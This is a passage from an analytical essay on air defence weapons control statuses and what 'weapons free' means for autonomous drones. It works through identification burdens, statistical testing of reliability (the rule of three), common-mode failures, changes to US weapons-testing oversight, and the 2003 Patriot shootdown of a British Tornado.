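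These quotations come from the 2017 edition of the manual. A newer edition came out on 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. Air defenders still use the statuses. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper without the authority of doctrine, lists weapons control status as one of three tools for running an air battle. The other two are the air defence warning, which rises from white to yellow to red as an attack becomes more likely, and the fire control order, which tells a unit to engage a particular target or to stop. Commanders choose the status separately from the warning, so a red warning does not automatically make weapons free.

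The table shows whether a crew may fire at a contact, leaving aside self-defence and direct orders.

| What the crew knows about the contact | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Neutral, such as an airliner on a normal route | No | No | Yes by the definition alone, but no under ordinary rules of engagement and the law |
| Friendly | No | No | No |

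The definition of "free" handles neutrals awkwardly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff elsewhere recognise four identities: hostile, friendly, neutral and unknown, the last being a contact that nobody has yet classed as any of the other three. But the definition of "free" sorts contacts only by whether they are positively identified as friendly, and a correctly identified airliner is not. Only the clause about the rules of engagement protects it. A missile crew would take that clause for granted, but a programmer turning the definition into code would have to remember to include it.

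### Who sets the status, and how it differs from rules of engagement

The area air defence commander, the officer responsible for defending a whole theatre against aircraft and missiles, declares the status for a particular area and time, and can delegate that power to regional or sector commanders. Several statuses can apply at once to different weapons, blocks of airspace or threats, so a missile battery might be "free" against ballistic missiles and "tight" against aircraft. Commanders can also declare a weapons free zone around an important site while the surrounding airspace stays tight or on hold.

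The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude air bases from the sites a weapons free zone can protect. The exception makes sense because friendly aircraft come and go there all day. An air base can instead have a base defence zone, with fixed procedures for entry, exit and identification friend or foe (IFF).

Rules of engagement are broader than a weapons control status and usually come from higher up. They set the circumstances in which forces may start or continue fighting, and they can restrict the kinds of target, the weapons and the places. For example, they may forbid a pilot to fire at an aircraft that is beyond visual range or across an international border. The weapons control status applies within those limits and sets how much identification a crew currently needs before firing. A crew under "free" still can't fire across the border if the rules forbid it, and no status can make an unlawful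 attack lawful.

The right of self-defence applies under all three statuses. The U.S. Air Force describes it as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, though the right may or may not extend to defending others. A unit under direct threat from a missile may normally shoot it down, whichever side launched it.

All of this was developed for the sky, which is more orderly than farmland. Friendly aircraft fly planned routes at planned heights, many carry transponders, and controllers can often speak to the pilots. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect planners to specify where returning aircraft switch their IFF equipment on and off, and to have a procedure for aircraft that cannot identify themselves. US infantry units use the same three words for fire on the ground, but tractors carry no transponders and follow no planned routes. A commander who declares a drone "weapons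 free" over twenty square kilometres of farms lacks most of the arrangements that make the term workable in the air.

### The reversed default

Crews treat a known enemy the same way under "tight" and "free", and neither status lets them attack a known friend. The difference is that a crew that cannot identify a contact holds fire under "tight" but may shoot under "free". Moving from "tight" to "free" therefore changes the shooter's task from recognising enemies to recognising friends.

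Suppose the evidence suggests a vehicle has a 30% chance of being enemy, a 5% chance of being friendly and a 65% chance of being civilian. That isn't enough to identify it as hostile, so under "weapons tight" a crew may not fire on it. Under "weapons free" the crew may destroy it because nothing positively identifies it as friendly, even though it is more than twice as likely to be civilian as enemy.

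Most recognisers in drones are poorly suited to "weapons free" because they are trained on pictures of enemy equipment, and a program that detects enemy tanks may not recognise friendly ones. IFF often can't solve this problem. Radio-silent drones can't use it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that many small American and allied drones have no IFF and look similar or identical to the enemy's. They report a comparable problem with aircrews who hunt enemy air-defence radars. Some friendly transmitters appear as "unknown" or "hostile" because nobody has properly told the crews about them, and the crews may attack them.

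"Free" also permits shooting but does not require it. A human crew under "free" can watch an unidentified aircraft descend slowly towards a civilian airport and decide to leave it alone. Software needs a rule, and the obvious one is to attack every contact that fails the friend test. Unless someone programs further conditions, a machine will attack more often under the same order than a crew that uses its discretion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that automated systems are not infallible and tell operators to use sound judgment to prevent friendly fire. Once a drone without a radio link has left the launcher, its operator can no longer use that judgment to stop an attack.

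"Tight" is less strict than it sounds. The 2017 definition attaches "positively" only to friends, though summaries often say that "tight" requires positive identification of an enemy. Crews can classify an aircraft as hostile indirectly. In procedural identification, they assume an aircraft is friendly while it keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times. If it breaks those rules and nothing else identifies it, they may assume it is hostile. They can also extend the identity of one aircraft to others flying in support of it, a method the Joint Chiefs of Staff compare to "guilt by association".

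A friendly pilot who strays from the route with a dead transponder can come under fire even under "weapons tight." Some systems assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this can lead to friendly fire and attacks on civilians, or can protect an enemy by mistake. The Patriot missile system has such a function, and Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The practical difference between "tight" and "free" depends on what counts as evidence of hostility under the rules of engagement.

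### What a commander assumes when no friends are present

If "free" puts the burden on recognising friends, a commander might reason that the burden disappears when there are none. With no friendly forces in the area, the drone cannot hit one, so it may as well attack everything it finds. That reasoning depends on five assumptions:

1. Everyone and everything in the area is either friend or enemy.
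2. Friends are absent and will stay absent.
3. The weapon will stay inside its area and its time limit.
4. Someone can withdraw the order.
5. Any mistakes will harm nobody who matters, which in practice means nobody whom the law protects or the commander wants to spare.

A reconnaissance team whose radio has failed drives home across the farmland two hours early. Headquarters was right that no friendly forces were there when it issued the order, but that is no longer true when the drone arrives. A commander who is sure that no friendly forces are present also has little reason to fit a friend detector or delay the launch until the patrol reports in, so the mistake is less likely to be caught. Air defenders expect this problem, so they plan return routes and may send fighters to inspect returning strike formations in case enemy aircraft are following them home.

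*Fleeing civilians.* Families leave the village at the edge of the search area in cars and on tractors. The absence of friendly forces does not protect them, because they are neither friends nor enemies. People often flee because fighting has started, so a road that was empty when surveyed before the attack may have civilians on it an hour later. An evacuation order beforehand reduces the numbers, but people who are old, ill or without a car may stay behind. The law presumes in cases of doubt that a person is a civilian, and a "free" order reverses that presumption.

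Even in the air, planners may lack full knowledge of civilian movements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask that the area air defence plan describe shipping lanes and international air traffic "if known". They also note that international air corridors stay open to civilian aircraft, including those the adversary operates, until the proper authority closes the route and warns pilots.

Even when everyone in the area belongs to the enemy's forces, some of them may have surrendered. A soldier who raises his hands is still not positively identified as friendly, and none of the three statuses has a category for an enemy who is out of the fight. The rules of engagement have to protect him, and someone, or something, has to be able to recognise the surrender. If friendly troops then come forward to collect the prisoners, the area no longer contains only enemies.

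The open sea has no farms or villages, and large ships are easy to see. A commander may know for certain that a small area contains only enemy warships. But a merchant ship at 15 knots crosses an area five kilometres wide in about 11 minutes, so the commander cannot remain certain for long without continued surveillance. Near ports and fishing grounds, the commander may never be certain. The law also protects survivors in the water after a successful attack, and the vessels that come to rescue them will enter the area after the order was given. A naval task force's missile engagement zone usually moves with it, so the traffic inside the zone changes as the force travels.

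The assumptions behind "weapons free" come closest to being true for incoming missiles. Nobody is aboard a ballistic missile, hardly any civilian object flies like one, and it cannot surrender. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that rules of engagement should normally allow crews to engage cruise and ballistic missiles as soon as they detect them, because the missiles have distinctive flight profiles, the warheads they may carry are dangerous, and crews have little time to respond. People can still be hurt if the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, or if debris from a successful interception falls on them. The Joint Chiefs tell planners to consider this debris when interceptions may happen over towns.

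### Boundaries, time limits and recall

Whether a weapon stays inside its area depends mostly on navigation. Suppose jamming shifts a drone's estimate of its position by 500 metres, at right angles to the long side of its five-by-four-kilometre area. The drone then searches a strip of 2.5 square kilometres outside the boundary, an eighth of the land it covers. The map in its memory is correct, and it registers no violation. If the patrol is waiting just beyond the boundary for permission to cross, it is now inside the area the drone is searching.

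The Joint Chiefs of Staff regard boundaries between sectors and between units as areas of risk, even for crews in contact with each other. They note that gunners who aim by eye often cannot recognise an airspace boundary, and advise keeping friendly air corridors out of these gunners' range where possible. A commander could likewise keep friendly forces and civilians well outside a drone's search area, though this is easier to arrange for friendly forces than for civilians.

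A time limit helps in every case except incoming missiles, where the attack ends too quickly for a limit to matter. It works only if the weapon reliably shuts itself off and the limit is shorter than the time it takes for who or what is in the area to change. That time might be ten minutes for the stretch of ocean, and it might be less for a road near a frightened village.

Recalling a weapon after launch is harder. Air defenders have two kinds of order for stopping an attack. After "cease fire" or "cease engagement", a unit stops firing at the target, but missiles already in flight may continue to it. After "hold fire", which is for emergencies, the unit must also stop missiles in flight from hitting the target if technically possible. This is impossible with a drone that has no antenna, so headquarters might discover the returning patrol well before the drone strikes and still be unable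 to save it.

A connected weapon would not necessarily solve this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that US forces generally send changes of status by voice and tactical chat instead of over the data links that join their combat systems, so someone has to hear or read the change and apply it. If a firing unit loses all communication with headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility for its weapons and continues under the existing rules, status and orders. The commander can still look out of the vehicle and notice that the situation has changed, but a drone that loses its link stays under the last status until it attacks something or its time runs out.

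### A hundred contacts

A hypothetical example shows how much of the danger comes from the recogniser and how much from who is in the area. A drone force finds 100 contacts, of which 60 are enemy, 5 friendly and 35 civilian, and has enough drones to attack them all.

Under "tight", the drones attack whatever the recogniser labels as enemy. The recogniser correctly labels 90% of enemies and mislabels 5% of non-enemies as enemy. With 60 enemies and 40 non-enemies, the drones therefore make 0.90 × 60 = 54 correct attacks and 0.05 × 40 = 2 wrongful ones. If a distribution shift such as snowfall raises the false-positive rate to 30% and leaves detection unchanged, wrongful attacks rise to 0.30 × 40 = 12.

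Under "weapons free", the drones attack everything they do not recognise as friendly. Suppose they recognise 90% of friends and never mistake an enemy for a friend. They would then attack all 60 enemies, all 35 civilians and, on average, 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 friends, for an expected total of 35.5 wrongful attacks.

| Who is there | Status | Enemies attacked | Friends attacked | Civilians attacked | Share of attacks that are wrongful |
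|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 enemy, 5 friendly, 35 civilian | Tight | 54 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 4% |
| The same, after the shift | Tight | 54 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 18% |
| The same, before or after the shift | Free | 60 | 0.5 | 35 | 37% |
| 60 enemy, 35 civilian | Free | 60 | 0 | 35 | 37% |
| 60 enemy | Tight, before or after the shift | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 enemy | Free | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Under "weapons free", removing friendly forces prevents only 0.5 of the 35.5 expected wrongful attacks. A perfect friend detector would prevent the same number. A commander who says that no friendly forces are present has therefore dealt with about 1% of the problem in this example.

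Removing the civilians as well eliminates wrongful attacks. If only enemy fighters are in the area, a false-positive rate of 30% does no harm, because the recogniser has nobody to mislabel as an enemy. Its errors can only make the drones miss targets. Whether the order is safe then depends almost entirely on knowing who is in the area.

Even if the drones attack only enemy fighters, some of those fighters may not be lawful targets. If 3 of the 60 have surrendered, the drones attack all 3 under "free" and an average of 2.7 under "tight". The stricter status hardly helps because the recogniser correctly labels those soldiers as enemy.

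### How sure the commander would have to be

With the original mix of contacts, changing from "tight" to "free" adds 6 attacks on enemies and 33.5 wrongful attacks. If *W* is again the harm of a wrongful attack and *M* the harm of letting a real target go, "free" does less harm only when 6*M* exceeds 33.5*W*, which means missing an enemy would have to be more than about 5.6 times as bad as attacking a civilian or a friend.

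A worse recogniser makes "free" look better. Suppose the snow also cuts detection to 60%, so that under "tight" the drones make 36 correct attacks and 12 wrongful ones. Switching to "free" now adds 24 correct attacks and 23.5 wrongful ones, so a commander who weighs a missed enemy and a wrongful attack equally would have almost no preference between the two statuses. But "free" still produces 35.5 wrongful attacks, as it did before. When a recogniser is failing and least able to protect people, a commander may be tempted to stop relying on it.

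The commander is also rarely certain about who is present. Let *q* be the probability that the 35 civilians are there after all, with 60 enemies certainly present and no friends. In normal weather, "free" still attacks 6 more enemies than "tight", but adds an expected 33.25*q* wrongful attacks. It does less harm than "tight" only if *q* is below 0.18 × *M*/*W*. That limit is 18% if a wrongful attack counts the same as a missed target, and 2% if it counts as nine times as bad. These limits depend on the invented numbers, but they show that the commander needs evidence about *q*, which has to come from watching the area because a laboratory test of the recogniser can't provide it.

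The results also depend heavily on how the programmers interpret "free". The drones in the example carry it out literally, but many real ones would probably keep the recogniser and attack only the objects it labels as enemy, with or without an extra check for friends. If the recogniser's errors are independent of the friend check, drones with the extra check make about 1.8 wrongful attacks in normal conditions and 10.7 after the false-positive rate rises to 30%, slightly fewer than under "tight" and far fewer than under literal "free". But the recogniser's brittleness matters again, because these drones have no other safeguard against attacking civilians.

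An officer told that a drone is "weapons free" therefore needs to know how its software treats unknown objects. One drone might attack anything that moves, while another might attack only what resembles a tank. In this example, the literal version makes about twenty times as many wrongful attacks as the milder one in normal conditions.

### When a "free" order is reasonable

"Tight" requires the machine to recognise an enemy who is trying not to be recognised, and camouflage can often keep the evidence too weak to fire on. Under "free", the machine must instead recognise friends, who want to be recognised and whose transponders, routes and codes the commander controls. Where those arrangements work and no third parties are present, "free" avoids relying on the machine to recognise enemies, the task it is most likely to fail. I find this a strong argument, and it gets stronger as the enemy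 gets better at deception.

Missing a target can also be catastrophic. Suppose the 60 enemies are missiles heading for a warship with 300 people aboard. At 90% detection, a crew under "tight" lets six through, and one may be enough to sink the ship. *M* is then very large, and waiting for better identification may leave too little time to intercept a missile. Insisting on "tight" could cause far more deaths than it prevents.

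American doctrine on who may decide to fire reflects some of this reasoning. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's example, the smallest short-range units may decide to engage cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries may decide to engage ballistic missiles. For enemy aircraft, the decision normally stays with a sector commander or higher. Crews have the most freedom where time is shortest and the target is least likely to have people on board. Those two conditions tend to occur together, so the practice doesn't show which one would justify that freedom on its own.

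Commanders can also accept more risk to friendly forces. When low-flying cruise missiles threaten, commanders may open a joint engagement zone, where fighters and ground-based missiles attack targets in the same airspace. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept some danger to friendly aircraft there, but they consider the zone appropriate only when commanders have high confidence in their shared picture of the tracks and in the measures that keep missiles from hitting friendly fighters.

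By the same standard, "free" is reasonable against missiles approaching a ship, and it can be reasonable for a short time in a small block of closed airspace. It is much harder to justify over the farmland. An evacuated strip of front line that reconnaissance drones watch day and night is an intermediate case. Civilians may be so rare there that *q* is below the commander's limit, but soldiers will still try to surrender.

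The strip also shows a difficulty with using "free" on land. The commander can know that the strip is empty of civilians only because people are watching it, and those people can often approve each target too. The order then adds most when too many enemies arrive for them to handle, or when jamming cuts the link after launch. If the link is cut, the watchers may still see a family drive into the strip, but they can no longer send that information to the drone.

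## How much testing shows that a weapon is reliable enough

A commander who knows exactly who is in the search area still needs to know how often the weapon attacks the wrong target. A maker's claim that a drone is "99% reliable" is not enough, because it could refer to the share of drones that reach the area or the share of images the recogniser labels correctly. A useful figure is the share of attacks made on the wrong target under stated conditions. For example, a maker might claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks are on the wrong target in summer daylight, over farmland with ten other vehicles for each armoured one.

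### What to count

A reliability claim has to state the mix of vehicles, because the same error rate per vehicle gives different error rates per attack in different traffic. Over the farmland with 20 armoured vehicles and 200 others, a recogniser that found 85% of the armour and mislabelled only 1 in 1,000 harmless vehicles as armour would direct about 1.2% of its attacks at harmless vehicles. Testers can measure the error rate per harmless vehicle, and a commander can then work out the rate per attack for the traffic expected that day.

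A weapon's error rate depends heavily on whether errors are counted per engagement or per observation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18%. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) compares that rate with how often the batteries could have made the same mistake. Sixty batteries were watching a sky in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so they had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat and did so very rarely. The rate per observation gives some indication of how well the software works, but a pilot would want to know both rates.

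### The rule of three

Suppose testers run *n* trials and see no wrongful engagement. The true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because the weapon may have been lucky. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers can then ask how high *p* could be before a clean run would be surprising, and by convention they set that point at a 5% chance:

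(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean trials, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 3 days |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 30 days |
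| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 300 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 8 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 4,700 trials to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. A good weapon can easily fail a test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, three times better than the standard, it has only a 37% chance of passing. A weapon that just misses the standard, with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, will pass about one time in twenty.

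Combat records usually contain far too few engagements to show that a weapon is reliable enough. Even if all 11 Patriot engagements had been correct, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 24%.

The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they all show much the same scene, so they don't count as 3,000 independent trials. Replaying varied stored images is an easy way to run many trials, but it tests only the recogniser. The drone at Zaporizhzhia probably recognised its intended target and then missed it, a failure that only flight trials could reveal.

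### Untested conditions and updated software

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 60 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in snow, the bound for snow is about 5%. If none did, the trials set no bound for snow, and distribution shift is a reason to expect a higher error rate there. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination of four seasons, five kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather would take 180,000 clean trials.

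Testers also have to think of which conditions to test. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew about the date line, but no test had shown what the software would do when the planes crossed it.

An enemy can make a weapon fail more often than its tests suggest. The rule of three assumes that conditions in use are drawn at random from the same mix as in the tests, so a condition that causes one failure in 1,000 trials would stay rare. An enemy who discovers that condition, perhaps a pattern of netting that makes a bus look like a tank, can reproduce it every day.

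Strictly, the count of trials starts again whenever engineers retrain the recogniser, because the earlier trials tested a different program. A unit that updates its software weekly and flies ten trials a day gets 70 trials of each version, enough for a bound of about 4%.

The rule is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that testers know nothing about the weapon except its test results. Engineers may know that a seeker switches on for only a few seconds, or that a new version gives the same labels as the old one on 100,000 stored images. Both facts justify more confidence than 70 flights alone. But the stored images come from conditions that someone has already encountered, so they provide little evidence of whether the update has created a new weakness in other conditions.

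Organisations that lack enough trials fall back on judgement, which can vary enormously. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later, which Scharre takes as a sign that the engineers were closer.

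### A thousand drones with the same flaw

Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, an army that makes 10,000 attacks should expect 10 wrongful ones, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. Scharre makes the same point with a weapon that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide in each encounter with friendly forces. Over millions of encounters, it would hit friendly forces hundreds of times, even though policymakers might reasonably think it safe.

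The expected number of failures doesn't show whether they happen separately or all at once. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones every day and each attacks once. In one fleet, each drone has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong thing. In the other, the drones fail only under one rare combination of light and weather, which occurs on one day in 1,000, and then they all fail together.

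| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful attacks per day | 1 | 1 |
| Share of days with none | 37% | 99.9% |
| A very bad day | 6 or more, about once in 1,700 days | 1,000, about once in 1,000 days |

The second fleet looks better on almost every day, and it has a 97% chance of getting through a 30-day trial without a wrongful attack. An officer who counted 30,000 clean attacks and applied the rule of three would conclude that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, but the true average is 1 in 1,000. The drones run the same software in the same weather, so the trial contained only 30 independent days. Thirty clean days show only that the chance of a catastrophic day is probably below 10%.

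Scharre considers people less exposed to this danger because they differ from one another, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. That is mostly right about recognising objects, but less so about relying on a wrong map or a false intelligence report, which can mislead every crew that receives it.

An army could divide its fleet evenly between two recognisers that different teams have trained on different images. If their weaknesses don't overlap, days with widespread failures would come twice as often, but each would affect only half the fleet. The army would also have to test both recognisers, with 3,000 trials for each.

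### The harm before a person regains control

Since failures cannot be ruled out, it also matters how much damage they do. Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do when it fails, before a person can correct it. It depends on the warhead and the surroundings, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice the failure and act. For a flaw in shared software, he adds up the damage potential of every weapon of that type in operation.

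He compares weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars, so the chance of mislabeling a given object would be the same in every case. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew already knows or suspects is there. The Harpy, a one-way drone, can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more opportunity to find a wrong target, though it can hit only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone that carried several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out. If the same drone had to send each target to a person for approval, that person could stop the attacks after the first mistake.

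For cheap one-way drones, which can each attack only once, the harm depends on how many the army launches before it learns of a problem. A unit that launches 20 a minute and takes 15 minutes to discover that the first ones are hitting buses has already sent 300. If it launches waves of 50 and checks the results of each wave before launching the next, it sends at most 50 before it can find the error. But smaller waves are easier to shoot down, and the checks need a reconnaissance drone or some other way to see what happened.

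Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control and still be more dangerous, because a fleet of them could do much more damage before anyone intervened. He wrote in 2016, when he could say that such weapons generally did not exist, and he deliberately set aside law and morality. He also insists that armies should weigh the risk of not using autonomous weapons, especially against missile salvos too large for human operators to handle.

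### Accidents in complex systems

Part of Scharre's case rests on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied why serious accidents happen in organisations that take safety seriously. Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" concerns systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure causes the next before people can respond.

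His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A pressure valve opened correctly but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

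No single fault was unusual, and testing each part alone would probably have missed the combination. A weapon's recogniser, navigation, map, radio link and crew are connected in similar ways. According to Scharre, human approval loosens the coupling because one wrong attack can't lead straight to the next while the weapon waits for an answer.

Apparently separate safeguards can fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Before the Fukushima meltdown of 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed topped its flood walls and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. Because the generators were in low-lying places, they gave much less protection than 13 independent ones would have. Similarly, 1,000 drones that share one recogniser provide much less evidence of reliability than 1,000 independent trials would.

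Perrow's theory explains accidents better than it predicts their frequency. Anything with a failure rate above zero will fail given enough time, so the claim that failure is inevitable doesn't distinguish a weapon that fails weekly from one that fails once in a century. Some organisations also have far fewer accidents than the theory might suggest. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then began a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE and has never lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre accepts this record but doubts that many armed forces could apply the same discipline to every autonomous weapon. His doubt seems reasonable for drones that units buy by the thousand and update every week.

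### Who tests American weapons

American weapons go through developmental tests, in which engineers check whether a design works as intended, and operational tests, in which troops use the weapon under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live-fire tests of autonomous systems and other systems that use AI. The Department of Defense (2025) later published a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems. The department's developmental testers acknowledge that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively.

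The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office, oversees the operational tests. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning rifles in Vietnam, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gives his reasons, which were that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

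Sources differ on the testing office's earlier size. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people, including military staff, while Warren's office gives 126 authorised civilian posts. Figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, add up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 that June and 45 in January 2026, about half the May total. The number of weapon programmes on the testing office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173.

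GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) finds that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff took on more programmes than they could handle, including some outside their expertise, and lost access to test data for about two months. They told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The staff have an interest in the size of their office, and GAO does not identify a faulty weapon that got through because of the cuts. But the loss of capacity is well documented, and its effects on weapons could take years to appear.

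In February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and its staff worried that the armed services might use that route to avoid tests. By the end of July, according to Warren's office, the department had removed the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Without such reports, outsiders are much less likely to learn a weapon's measured failure rate or the conditions under which it was measured.

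Written guidance for buying AI also has gaps. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed two imaginary programs through the planning rules for military software, one that recommended targets to a human operator and one that planned fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance on testing the targeting program as explicit, but only when its managers also consulted supplementary documents on AI. They found only partial guidance on when to retrain a model and how to notice that its performance is drifting.

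It was also rated only partial on traceability, which means keeping a record that connects each fielded version to the data, model and settings that produced it. Any claim based on the rule of three needs this record, because 3,000 trials without a failure are evidence about a drone only if it runs the version that passed them. The ratings are one analyst's judgements about hypothetical programmes, so they show where the written rules are weak, not how real programme offices behave.

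### When delay is the greater risk

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. According to ExecutiveGov, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. They must accept test results from other services, and may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days. A corrected version of 5 November still emphasises speed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

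The memo covers only counter-drone systems and leaves the rules for operating them unchanged. These systems are among the easier weapons to justify fielding early, since small drones carry no people. But *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to use them around bases and critical infrastructure in the United States, where a stray shot could hit a passer-by or an airliner.

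The argument behind the memo is sound in principle. Suppose a counter-drone gun would prevent two deaths a month, and six more months of testing have a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill 50 people. The testing would save an expected five lives, but 12 people would die because of the delay. If the chance of finding the flaw were 30%, the testing would save an expected 15 lives and justify the delay. In general, further testing saves lives on balance when *qK* is greater than *LT*, where *q* is the chance that it finds and fixes a deadly flaw, *K* is the number of deaths the flaw would cause, *L* is the number of deaths the weapon would prevent each month, and *T* is the delay in months.

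Testing also has diminishing returns. At ten clean trials a day, the first month lowers the upper bound to 1%, and it takes nine more months to reach 0.1%. If a gun will fire 50 times, a 1% rate means 0.5 expected wrongful engagements, which a commander whose base is under attack might reasonably accept. The same rate means 100 expected wrongful engagements for a drone fleet that will make 10,000 attacks.

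Neither ExecutiveGov nor Vincent reports an estimate of how many people delay has killed, so the size of *L* rests on the department's own sense of urgency. If officials applying the memo don't treat a retrained recogniser as a material change, a safety review could remain in force after the software it examined has been replaced. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which probably makes approval the easier choice when the evidence is thin.

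Interim approval makes most sense for a few weapons at the bases under the heaviest attack. This provides much of the benefit while limiting the harm a shared flaw can do before someone notices it. If crews record every engagement and the software stays the same, this early use also adds to the number of trials.

Armies can also shorten *T* without running fewer trials. CNAS (2025) recommends adapting the safety rules for test ranges to uncrewed systems, because they have no crew to be killed in a crash. If that allowed 50 trials a day instead of ten, 3,000 trials would take two months.

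## Air defence systems that shot down the wrong aircraft

Official inquiries into shootdowns cover the orders, misunderstandings and broken radios that surround a weapon in war, many of which are missing from a trial at a test range. Some of the most thoroughly investigated errors involve Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile system, and Aegis, which connects radar, computers and missiles on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. In these cases the machines sorted radar detections using rules programmed by engineers rather than learned recognisers, so the cases don't show how often a trained network fails in snow. They are still the best-documented evidence of what happens when a machine's label determines which firing rule applies. Investigators had flight data, wreckage and witness statements, and could also identify which of the programmed rules was wrong.

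### The Tornado over Kuwait

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. An American Patriot missile hit the second jet, ZG710, at about 18,000 feet, just after it had begun its descent, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what an RAF board of inquiry found.

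The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, but their system also looked for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals and so threaten the battery itself. It classified an object as an anti-radiation missile from its flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. An IFF query got no answer, and they fired.

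The label was already based partly on the silence, so the silence gave the crew no independent reason to believe the label.

The transponder had passed a ground check before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The board concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and that some faults of this kind gave no sign in the cockpit. Aircraft with failed IFF had a procedure to follow, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

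The battery could send the encrypted IFF query, called Mode 4, but nobody had also loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely. But the missing codes mattered only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1, and a power failure might have stopped it from answering in either mode.

The crew also knew little about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

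### Whether the self-defence rule bypassed the control status

The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the battery was under "weapons tight", a control status that requires a crew to identify a target as hostile before firing. The Ministry of Defence's summary does not mention a control status, so this detail relies on a secondary account.

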